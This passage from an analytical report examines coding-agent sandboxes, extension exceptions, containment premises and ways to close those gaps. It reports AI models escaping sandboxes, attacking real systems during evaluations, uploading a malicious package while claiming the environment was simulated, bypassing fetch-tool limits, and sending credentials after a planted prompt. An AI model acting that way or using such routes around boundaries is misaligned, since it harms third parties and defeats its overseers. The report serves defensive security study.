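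This openness has led to a dispute over MCP, the shared format for tool servers. The security company OX Security reported that MCP's standard way of starting a local server could let an attacker run other commands on the user's computer. SecurityWeek reports that providers commonly took no action and suggested that the behavior was "by design". *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, all called the behavior expected. They mainly argued that a universal standard has to leave developers flexibility.

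### How much access each reason requires

An extension that needs something the sandbox blocks may not need the rest of the user's files, logins and network access. The table shows whether the extension needs that wider access in one example of each reason.

| Reason | Example | What the example needs | Does it need full user access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible tools | Building software with Docker | A Docker service | Only if it must use the computer's own Docker service |
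| Approval fatigue | Running tests without a prompt | Nothing beyond the sandbox, if the tests work there | No |
| Rules that run every time | Reformatting each edited file | That file, the formatter and its settings | No |
| Company systems | Querying a local database | A connection to the database and a login for it | No |
| Outside developers | A plugin that nobody has written yet | Unknown in advance | Not necessarily |

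Docker comes closest to requiring full access, because an agent that controls the computer's own Docker service effectively controls the computer. But an agent doesn't always need that service. Anthropic points users to Docker Sandboxes, which runs the agent in a small virtual machine with a separate Docker service. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can also wrap a single tool server, so even a server that runs on the host can be restricted.

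Approval fatigue is a reason to show users fewer prompts, and the sandbox did that while also limiting what the agent could do. Removing both the prompts and the sandbox needs another justification, such as work that can't run inside the sandbox.

The reasons for running a hook every time don't justify giving it broad access. The harness could run a formatter after every edit and still prevent it from reading the user's login keys.

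Flexibility for outside developers is the hardest reason to test. A vendor can't write a suitable set of limits for a plugin that doesn't exist yet, though the plugin's author could declare what it needs. The best explanation for full access may be that it works without setup. The alternative takes more work. Under Apache Magpie's approach, for each tool that the sandbox breaks, somebody has to find the cause, widen one setting and write a line explaining why.

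### Commercial motives

Commentators also see competition as a reason for these features. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026) argues that coding agents now compete on how much work they can do autonomously and how much friction they can remove without losing users' trust. This is Flowhat's inference, but it fits Anthropic's productivity claims well. Anthropic has also said that as agents become more capable, the growing disadvantage of not deploying them tips the balance "heavily toward adoption", provided vendors can make the products safe.

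*SemaClaw* argues that as models become more alike, the harness is becoming the main difference between products. It cites an experiment in which LangChain raised task completion on a benchmark from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. A vendor competing on its harness has good reason to make it easy to extend. However, the experiment measured the value of a better harness, and a harness can improve without giving extensions more access.

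### Who is responsible for an extension's access

Vendors generally hold users responsible for the extensions they install and the folders they trust. Anthropic tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." Its proposal for function hooks similarly left restrictions on plugins to an organization's administrators.

In practice, Anthropic's response to these reports has depended on whether a project's code runs before or after the user consents. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received reports of three flaws that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to anything, and fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* concerns programs that a project can start after the user has trusted its folder. Anthropic declined that report as outside its threat model, on the grounds that trusting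 a folder means consenting to its full configuration.

Vendors have reasonable grounds for this position. The computer belongs to the user, who could run the same programs without an agent. A vendor often can't tell whether a server that reads a company's database is a threat or what the company wants. Developers are also used to this arrangement. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* compares Claude Code's trust prompt to the one in VS Code, a widely used code editor. Anthropic notes that developers already use `npm install` to install JavaScript packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports a similar argument from the security company ARMO that starting a local tool server is no more dangerous than installing such a package.

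These comparisons show that the risk is familiar, but a common habit can still be unsafe. The argument also depends on users understanding what they accept. In September 2025, Anthropic itself treated an unclear trust prompt as a security flaw and rewrote it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025) records that the prompt did not properly explain that accepting it allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without asking again. Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to draw the boundary at consent, but objects that the prompt in version 2.1 and later doesn't tell users what they are permitting.

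Even a careful user may find it hard to work out what a session will load. Anthropic warns that a project's list of tool servers may not be complete, because plugins, online connectors and the user's other settings can add more. A user's approval can also become outdated, because the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time. With a local tool, the user can avoid this by inspecting it and keeping the same version.

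The comparison with package managers is weakest where the agent reads other people's text. A user could in principle inspect a package's code before installing it, but what an agent does with a tool also depends on what it reads later. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then brings a project's malicious instructions straight to the model. The user agreed to the connector but may never have seen those instructions. It is fair to hold users responsible for choosing a program, but much less so for how a stranger's text leads a model to use it.

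Users can also pass on instructions without reading them closely. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but also told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Under a strict rule of user responsibility, the employee would count as having approved the task by starting it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

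For Cowork, Anthropic accepts that many users can't judge shell commands and says administrators should set a boundary that is "absolute and always-on". Its treatment of local tool servers fits poorly with that principle. These servers run outside Cowork's virtual machine, like any other software the user installs, and Anthropic relies on administrators to decide which ones to enable. Users without an administrator have to decide for themselves.

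## Does containment still support a claim of safety?

Whoever is responsible for the exceptions, a company that lets an agent work on its code will want to know the worst that the agent could do. Containment offers an answer that doesn't depend on understanding the model. The full argument has five premises:

1. The boundary limits everything inside it.
2. Every effect the agent can cause passes through the boundary.
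3. The agent cannot alter the boundary.
4. Someone informed and independent approves each exception.
5. The configuration in use is the one that somebody assessed.

If all five are true, the harm the agent can do is bounded, whatever the model intends.

Bounded harm can be large. An agent that can write only to a project folder can still put a subtle flaw into software that thousands of people later install. The containment argument only lets an assessor list the worst cases in advance. It can work for an agent with built-in exceptions, as long as the list includes everything those exceptions make possible.

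### Where the premises come from

Computer scientists worked out most of this in the 1970s. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to use files, devices and other resources. It had to resist tampering, which corresponds to the premise that the agent can't alter the boundary. It had to run at every access, so that every effect passes through it. It also had to be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, so that they could confirm it worked.

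In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem: how to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program leak that data. One of his rules is that any untrusted program a confined program calls must be confined too. Coding agents satisfy this rule only if the hooks and tool servers outside the sandbox deserve trust. Lampson also pointed out that a program can leak information through side effects not meant for communication, such as how heavily it loads the computer. Even a good sandbox therefore probably doesn't block every way a program inside it could leak data.

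Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote the rule of least privilege, also set out the principle of complete mediation in 1975, which Hegelich and colleagues quote as "every access to every object must be checked for authority". In the same paper, they recommended "a protection mechanism that requires two keys to unlock it", which is close to the premise about approval. An agent that can both request and grant an exception holds both keys. They also warned that mistakes that open unwanted access paths "will not be noticed during normal use". A sandbox that never started is an example, because the agent's commands work at least as well without it.

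Modern harnesses have many places where a check could be missing. In Joshi's model, six kinds of input count only as data until the permission layer allows otherwise: the model's replies, tool results and web pages, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is there. A sandbox around shell commands limits some of what the model's replies can cause, but it doesn't limit programs that an extension starts by itself. Joshi also assessed Crewroom against nine rules on permissions and sandboxing, and found that three held and four did not, with two left untested. Joshi wrote the rules and hasn't met them all, so other harnesses probably have gaps too.

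### Which premise each exception weakens

The table matches the escape hatches covered so far with the premise that each one weakens most.

| Escape hatch | Premise it mainly weakens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's socket, opened to sandboxed commands | 1. The boundary limits everything inside it | The sandbox still runs, but the permission effectively opens the whole computer |
| Excluded command | 2. Every effect passes through the boundary | The sandbox never sees the command's file and network access |
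| Elevated tool | 2. Every effect passes through the boundary | Every shell command runs on the host while elevation lasts |
| Command hook or local tool server | 2. Every effect passes through the boundary | The harness starts the program outside the sandbox |
| Extension that the agent can write or edit | 3. The agent cannot alter the boundary | The agent can change code that checks it or that has more access than it does |
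| Retry outside the sandbox | 4. Someone informed and independent approves | An older rule or a permissive mode can approve the retry without a prompt |
| Tools that a skill pre-approves | 4. Someone informed and independent approves | The skill's author, possibly a stranger, gives the approval |
| Auto-approval | 4. Someone informed and independent approves | A rule, the sandbox or a second model replaces the person's answer |
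| Running commands when the sandbox cannot start | 5. The configuration in use is the one assessed | The settings list a sandbox that isn't running |
| Extension that changes after the user trusts it | 5. The configuration in use is the one assessed | The code that runs differs from the code somebody reviewed |

Most escape hatches bypass the boundary without changing its limits, so few weaken the first premise. That premise fails more often because of software flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one example, OpenAI's disclosure that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation.

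Anthropic also searched records of its recent evaluations for escapes. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. The problems it did find came from how people had set up the sandbox. Models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

If the user excludes one command from the sandbox, an assessor can work out how much worse the worst case becomes from what that command can reach. The assessor has no reliable limit to report when the agent can rewrite code that runs outside the sandbox, or when nobody knows which settings are in force.

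### Effective access

An agent's effective access is everything its sandbox allows, together with everything allowed by each exception that the agent can trigger or influence. Suppose S is the set of resources that sandboxed commands can use, and X₁ to Xₙ are the sets that the exceptions open. The effective access E is then their union:

E = S ∪ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

A resource belongs to E if at least one of these sets contains it.

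An agent triggers an exception when its own action makes the exempt code run, for example when it edits a file and the edit sets off a hook. It influences an exception when it changes what the exempt code does, perhaps by writing a file that the code reads. If the agent can do neither, the exception adds nothing to its effective access.

In this invented example, a developer's laptop gives access to ten important resources. The sandbox is stricter than Claude Code's default and stops commands from reading anything outside the project folder and a temporary folder. The developer has set up three exceptions.

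| Route | What the agent gains | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Project folder, temporary folder, package registry | 3 |
| Local tool server | Test database, issue tracker | 5 |
| Excluded deployment command | Cloud login, production server | 7 |
| Formatting hook whose script the agent can edit | Remote-login keys, personal documents, package-publishing token | 10 |

Someone who read only the sandbox settings would count three resources, but the agent can reach all ten. It can reach the last three through the hook, because the hook's script runs with the developer's full access and is in the project folder, where the agent can write. Trusting the hook by its hash wouldn't prevent this if the hash covered the configuration but not the script.

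The developer might worry most about the production server and stop excluding the deployment command. The total would stay at ten, because an agent that can rewrite the hook's script could still use the cloud login. Moving the script out of the agent's reach instead would lower the total to seven, and doing both would lower it to five. When exceptions overlap, closing one may achieve nothing until the user closes another.

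The totals of five and seven apply only if the tool server and the deployment command do just what they are meant to do. Both run with the developer's full access, so a flaw in either could expose all ten resources. An assessor who hasn't examined the programs' code should count everything they can reach.

Even the full union can be too small if the assessor considers only the laptop. A cloud login opens other systems, which may hold more logins, so the assessor has to keep adding what each login opens until nothing new appears. An internal tool can extend access in the same way. Hegelich and colleagues describe an October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which affected about $6.34 billion. The attackers compromised one developer's computer and then used an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers.

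A list of resources also doesn't show what an agent can do by combining them. Reading a customer database and posting to an issue tracker may each be acceptable, but an agent that can do both can publish the customers' details. Hegelich and colleagues tested twelve attacks of five steps each. Even an idealized policy that took the agent's task into account but checked each step separately missed four of them. The test was small and its designers were evaluating their own system, but the same problem affects any approval process that checks commands one at a time.

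### How approval errors add up

Effective access describes the worst case. In practice, the agent's access often depends on a series of approvals, and even a small error rate matters when there are many approvals.

Suppose an agent makes 40 requests to leave its sandbox, and each has a 2% chance of being a harmful request that the approver wrongly grants. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

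Halving either the error rate to 1% or the number of requests to 20 reduces that chance to about 33%. For the chance to stay at 5% over 40 requests, the approver could wrongly grant only about one request in 780.

The 2% figure depends on how often requests are dangerous and how often the approver approves the dangerous ones. Anthropic's paid testers, described earlier, approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. If approvers like these wrongly approve 2% of all requests, about one request in 43 is dangerous. Auto mode's classifier missed 11% of the same commands. If it reviewed the same 40 requests, the chance of at least one wrongful approval would fall from 55% to about 10%.

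Real requests are rarely independent. An approver who always misses one kind of command will make several mistakes in some sessions and none in others. At the same average error rate, a session is then less likely to contain a mistake than the calculation suggests. But an attacker or a model can reword a rejected request and try again, which makes a mistake more likely. The calculation shows why the number of requests matters, but it can't predict the risk of a real session.

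### When a person approves each exception

Defenders of current products can reply that a person approves each exception, so the model never decides alone. This argument holds if the person sees the exact command, understands what it can reach outside the sandbox, and gets few enough requests to read each one properly. The approval must also cover only that command. A developer who approves a single `git checkout` in Claude Code's manual mode comes close to meeting these conditions.

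The defense is weaker when one approval covers many later actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an example in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

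In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The experts who opened the connection were independent of the model, but they had approved internet access in general, not each action the model took online. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

A second model can review every action, and such a reviewer greatly reduced successful attacks in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. The reviewer's independence depends partly on what it reads. In September 2026, Anthropic tested several monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three.

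Another set of monitors, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the main public registry for Python software while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. The monitor accepted this reasoning and concluded that no real harm was taking place. A reviewer that relies on the agent's own account of its situation can repeat the agent's mistakes or accept its excuses.

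### When the exempt code belongs to the user

Another reply is that hooks belong to the user, not the agent. The user wrote or installed them and could run the same code by hand, so perhaps the hooks' access shouldn't count as the agent's.

This is right if the agent can neither change the code nor steer it. Suppose a hook plays a fixed sound at the end of each reply, and its script is in a folder the agent can't write to. The agent can trigger the hook but gains no access from it. Commands the user types directly into Claude Code are similar. Anthropic says these usually run outside the sandbox, and the model doesn't choose them, although a user might copy one from the model's reply.

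Most useful hooks, however, take input from the agent. A formatter reads the file the agent has just edited, and a guard reads the command the agent wants to run. Claude Code also starts less visible programs outside the sandbox, including monitors that come with plugins and the command that fills the status line. It also starts language servers there to analyze a project's code, much of which the agent may have written. All of these run with the user's full access.

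In *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported findings in July about trusted programs outside the sandbox reading what the agent had produced.

Ownership alone therefore doesn't determine whether a hook's wider access counts as part of the agent's effective access. An assessor has to check that the agent can't write to the hook's script, its settings, or anything else the hook treats as instructions, and that the hook handles the agent's text safely as data. If the hook passes these checks, the assessor can leave its wider access out. If nobody has checked, the assessor should count it. This is consistent with Lampson's rule, provided that "trusted" means somebody has examined how the program handles hostile input.

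Joshi applies a similar idea to permissions, requiring that any lasting permission a person grants be stored where the model can't reach it. Joshi reports that Crewroom meets this requirement. Without such protection, an agent could turn one approved action into permission for many others.

### When exceptions are off by default

Vendors can also point out that most exceptions are off by default. Hooks, excluded commands and local tool servers do nothing until a user adds them. An assessor who examines a product with its default settings can ignore many features, as long as people use those settings and nothing changes them unnoticed.

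But protections are often off by default too. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and even when it is on, Claude Code can still retry commands outside it or run without it if the sandbox is unavailable. Defaults also change between versions, as the starting permission mode did in August 2026.

The effect of a setting can also depend on where somebody sets it. If a user turns off unsandboxed retries in their personal settings, the project's other sandbox settings still apply, and these can exclude commands from the sandbox. If someone turns off these retries in centrally managed settings, or with an option when starting Claude Code, the harness ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox. Two developers who have both turned off unsandboxed retries could therefore have different protection when they open the same repository.

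The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 show how long a wrong configuration can last. In four incidents, Claude was told during an evaluation that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents in July. That scan missed some relevant transcripts, and in August Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

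Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every cybersecurity evaluation and to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.

These incidents are also evidence in favor of containment. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary coding agents misbehave, because the models were attempting hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. But a harness's active settings can also differ from the intended ones. Relying on safe defaults works best when somebody checks the active settings after each update, confirms that the sandbox has started, and prevents project files from loosening its restrictions.

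### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's next disclosure concerned less extreme behavior. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
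- getting around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

Claude didn't have to break out of anything on Anthropic's side to take the first three kinds of action. Once an agent has live web access, requests to other people's websites pass through the boundary as intended. A sandbox can protect the computer it runs on and still let the agent cause harm elsewhere. Anyone who claims that an agent's harm is bounded therefore has to include harm to other people's systems or say plainly that the claim excludes it.

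The limits on the fetch tool applied to only one route to the web, and Claude found a way to reach pages they should have blocked. A limit on one tool contains the agent only if it also applies to every other route to the same resource, a requirement known as complete mediation.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes that route, so the result no longer depends on how well the model behaves with web access. Developers may find this harder to do because some of their work needs the network, as the lost tasks in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* showed.

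Anthropic selected these examples and left out details that could expose weaknesses in the websites. The examples show what Claude can do with an open connection, but not how often it does so.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Containment is also part of a broader safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report covers, among other things, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It then moves to claims about the models' aims, and only then to safeguards, which include sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and monitoring.

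In the report, Anthropic says that with these safeguards, catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. If the misalignment is pervasive and nobody knows about it, mitigation is only "somewhat likely". Anthropic is therefore not claiming that its safeguards hold "whatever the model intends", a guarantee that would be most valuable in the second case.

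METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report on October 20, 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access to information that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. They could therefore check whether the written argument is coherent, but not whether the sandboxes and monitors work as the report describes.

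Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

Anthropic's report assesses the risk of a catastrophe, not the exceptions built into a coding product. But its first claim is about what the models are unlikely to be able to do, and a safety claim that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to be reassessed whenever a more capable model arrives. Containment was attractive because its limits were supposed to hold for the next model too, but they can hold only if the model can't use the exceptions to get around them.

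## Closing the exceptions or moving the boundary outward

An organization can keep a model away from the exceptions without waiting for vendors to redesign their extensions. It can switch the exceptions off and lose some features, or it can put the whole harness inside a larger boundary, so that hooks and tool servers are restricted too. The larger boundary keeps most of the features but leaves several paths to the outside.

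### Switching exceptions off

In Claude Code, administrators do this with managed settings, which an organization deploys to its developers' machines. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that these override user and project settings, except in a few cases where the user or project value is stricter.

If an administrator sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, Claude Code stops retrying commands outside the sandbox and ignores exclusions in a project's files. But according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, exclusions in a developer's personal settings still apply, and administrators can't lock that list. So if a developer has excluded Docker, the agent can still run it with full access. The administrator could add a permission rule forbidding Docker, though Anthropic doesn't treat such rules as a firm boundary around a program.

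The `failIfUnavailable` setting stops Claude Code from starting without its sandbox, so developers who run it directly on Windows can't use it. If the sandbox fails after passing the startup check, the session continues but refuses every command that should have run in the sandbox. As an exception, sessions in Anthropic's hosted environments can start with only a warning, and they then don't enforce the organization's file and network rules for the sandbox. The setting also doesn't make the sandbox strict, because developers can still add writable folders to a running sandbox.

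The `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins, along with any mods users have installed. It still allows hooks that the organization deploys, hooks from plugins that the organization forces on, and hooks that a developer's program registers through the Agent SDK. Fewer hooks therefore run outside the sandbox, and the administrator chooses most of them, but each one can reach as much as before. Tool servers need a separate allowlist, and approved local servers also run outside the sandbox.

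These settings work only if they reach every session. An organization can deliver them through its device management system, Anthropic's web console or a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others, without a warning. Suppose one team puts the hook restriction in a file on each laptop, and another team later sets a default model in the console. The console ranks higher, so project hooks start running again. The `/status` command shows which source Claude Code skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can merge the sources instead.

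If an administrator enters an invalid value for `allowManagedHooksOnly`, Claude Code enforces the restriction anyway, but Anthropic's list of settings that fail safely in this way doesn't include `allowUnsandboxedCommands` or `failIfUnavailable`. Even correct settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by using a different agent. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can also edit the settings file.

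Stricter settings may also mean more prompts. Since version 2.1.324, sandboxed commands in Claude Code no longer skip approval by default, so an organization that wants fewer prompts has to turn on auto-allow.

### Putting the whole harness inside

With a larger boundary, nobody has to find and close each exception separately. The table compares four ways to enlarge the boundary on a developer's own computer.

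| Boundary | What it encloses | What it shares with the computer | Setup effort, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | The harness and the programs it starts | The kernel, and any files and network hosts the rules permit | Low |
| Development container | The harness, terminal, language servers and build tools | The kernel and the project folder | Medium |
| Custom container | Whatever the organization puts in it | The kernel and any folders the organization mounts | Medium to high |
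| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The physical hardware and any folders the user mounts | High |

The sandbox runtime doesn't need Docker, but it is still a research preview. It starts with no network access and very few writable folders, so the user has to open what Claude Code needs, including its configuration folder. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to the settings there could add a hook or tool server, which would run without a sandbox the next time the developer started Claude Code normally. The user therefore has to block writes to those settings files. The runtime automatically protects the project's Git hooks and its list of tool servers. On Linux, however, it sets the list of protected files at launch, so Anthropic advises users to review anything the session created.

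A development container gives everyone on a team the same environment. The developer's editor runs on the host and connects to the container, where the harness and build tools run. Anthropic's *Development containers* points out that the files defining the container are usually in the project's repository, so anyone who can change the repository can remove a policy those files install. Claude Code can also run outside the container, so an organization that wants to require the container has to use device management or similar software.

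An organization can set stricter limits with a custom container. For example, it can remove the container's network connection and make the agent send every request through a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards requests and can refuse some of them.

Both kinds of container share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* suggests gVisor, which intercepts most of a program's requests to the kernel and handles them itself. Programs that open and close many files may run up to 200 times slower under gVisor.

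A virtual machine doesn't share the host's kernel, and it can start quickly. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one in less than an eighth of a second. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their safety depends on the software that runs them.

### What still crosses the boundary

The most useful opening in the boundary is usually the project folder, since the developer wants the agent's work back. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes two ways to share the folder with Docker Sandboxes, which are small virtual machines.

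With a direct mount, the agent and the developer use the same files. Docker states that there is "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem". If the agent changes a build file inside the virtual machine and the developer later builds the project on the laptop, the agent's changes run with the developer's full access. Changes to editor settings, Git hooks and other coding agents' settings can have the same effect, and changes to Git hooks don't appear in `git diff`. If the developer has already trusted the folder in Claude Code on the laptop, Claude Code may also not show a new prompt about a hook that the agent added.

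In clone mode, the virtual machine can read the developer's repository but can't change it. The agent works on a private copy, and the developer fetches its commits and chooses which ones to merge. A Git hook that the agent plants in its copy therefore never reaches the laptop. A harmful change to a build file still can if the developer merges it without noticing. Docker recommends treating files that the agent has changed like a proposal from an untrusted contributor, and in clone mode the developer can review them that way before merging.

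In clone mode, the agent can still read the entire project folder, including files that Git ignores, which often contain passwords. Docker also lets users start a virtual machine without any project folder. Anthropic's Claude Cowork lets users share a folder on their computer as read-only, with full write access, or with permission to write but not delete.

Credentials can also leak. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code runs in a development container without permission prompts, a malicious project can send out anything accessible inside the container, including Claude Code's own login credentials. It recommends using tokens that are short-lived or work for only one repository. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* removes environment variables that look like credentials before the agent starts.

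Docker can keep a key out of the virtual machine. The agent sends a request without the key, and a proxy on the host adds it. The agent can't copy the key, but it can still make requests that use it. Similarly, keys for logging in to remote servers stay on the host by default, but any process in the virtual machine can request authentication with them. An assessor should therefore count whatever those keys open as part of the agent's effective access.

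Data can also leave through permitted network hosts. Cowork's network filter was supposed to keep workspace files from leaving, but an outside report showed that they could leave through an approved domain. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request to that domain belonged to the user's session. It concluded that approving a domain means approving everything an agent can do there. For instance, approving a code-hosting site so that an agent can download packages may also let it upload files to a stranger's account.

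A remote tool server runs on someone else's computer, so the outer boundary contains only the agent's connection to it. Where a local tool server runs depends on the product. If all of Claude Code runs in an ordinary container, so do the local servers it starts. According to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local servers registered through the gateway run on the host, outside the virtual machine. They can use the host's network and any files and credentials the user makes available.

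Docker Sandboxes also have an exception, since a project can include an environment file with commands that run on the host with the user's privileges. Docker shows these commands to the user and asks for approval before running them, so the safety of this exception depends on the user reading them carefully.

### One project under both repairs

Suppose a team wants its agent to build container images, reformat each file it edits, and read and update tickets through a remote issue-tracker server. The team uses Claude Code with the per-command sandbox turned on. The project's settings exclude Docker from the sandbox and define a formatting hook whose script is in the project folder.

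An administrator now switches the exceptions off with managed settings. They turn the sandbox on for everyone, forbid unsandboxed retries, require the sandbox to start, and allow only managed hooks and the issue-tracker server.

The container builds stop working because Claude Code ignores the project's exclusion and Docker can't run in the sandbox. The administrator could exclude Docker for everyone, but that would reopen the widest exception. It would be safer to have a separate build server create the images after someone reviews the agent's changes.

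The formatting hook also stops working until the administrator deploys it centrally and moves the script somewhere the agent can't write. It then works as before, with the developer's full access. The formatter still reads files that the agent wrote, and some formatters can load code named in a project's settings, so the administrator should turn that feature off. The issue tracker works throughout.

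If the team instead runs Claude Code in a Docker Sandbox in clone mode, all three functions still work. The agent builds images with the virtual machine's own Docker service, and the team only has to permit the hosts that supply the base images. The project's hook works unchanged. The agent can still rewrite the hook's script but gains almost nothing, because the hook and the agent are confined to the same virtual machine. The agent reaches the issue tracker through Docker's gateway.

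The table shows what each repair does for the five premises of the containment argument.

| Premise | Exceptions switched off | Virtual machine with a cloned project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The boundary limits everything inside it | Depends on the sandbox's settings, as before | Holds if the virtual machine has no serious flaw |
| 2. Every effect passes through the boundary | Partly restored, since the managed hook still runs outside | Restored for the laptop, but not for actions on the issue tracker |
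| 3. The agent cannot alter the boundary | Restored if the agent can't change the hook's script or make the formatter load code | Restored, because the machine's limits are set outside it |
| 4. Someone informed and independent approves each exception | Restored for retries and hooks, but developers can still exclude commands | Partly restored, since the team approves hosts and logins but not each use of them |
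| 5. The configuration in use is the one assessed | Restored if the settings reach every session | Not restored unless somebody checks that developers use the virtual machine |

The virtual machine is the better fix for this project because it keeps the container builds and removes the hook's access to the laptop, which managed settings can't do. A team that doesn't build containers might reasonably choose managed settings, which need no new environment.

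The team can also use both, but a policy stored on the laptop doesn't automatically apply inside a virtual machine. Anthropic says Claude Code can't see the device's managed settings when it runs inside Cowork's full virtual machine. The team would have to deliver the policy through Anthropic's servers or build it into the virtual machine.

Neither fix limits what the agent can do on the issue tracker. If a stranger's ticket contains a prompt injection, the agent could copy private source code into a public reply. A read-only login for the tracker would prevent the reply, but it would also stop the agent from updating tickets.

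## Giving an extension only the access it needs

An extension can be limited to what its job requires by starting it with no access and granting it only the files and connections it needs. Neither managed settings nor a virtual machine imposes that limit.

The idea dates from the era of shared mainframes. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro take it from a model that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in 1966, and argue that later researchers underrated the model.

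### Names, rights and access lists

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. "Unforgeable" means a program can't make one up by guessing a name or number. The program has to create the resource itself or receive the capability from something that already holds it.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that each copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes `cp` the two file names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` the open connections, which Unix calls file descriptors. On an ordinary computer, `cat` still runs with the user's full access, but it doesn't need that access for this job.

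A formatting hook usually works like `cp`. The harness passes it the name of the file the agent edited, and the hook opens that file with the developer's access. This is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through.

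Most operating systems control files with access lists, which record what each account may do with each file. In a capability system, each running program has a list of the resources it may use. In theory the two hold the same information, because access lists are the columns of a table and capability lists are its rows. Miller and colleagues call this equivalence a myth, partly because the table doesn't specify whether a row stands for an account or a single running program. They knew of no access-list system that treated each running program separately. If the access list on a developer's login keys lets the developer read them, a formatter the developer runs can read them too, because the system treats it as the developer.

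### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example of what goes wrong, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system folder. The company gave the compiler permission to write to that folder so it could save statistics on which language features people used. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

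The compiler had access from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It could not tell the operating system whose access it meant to use for each file.

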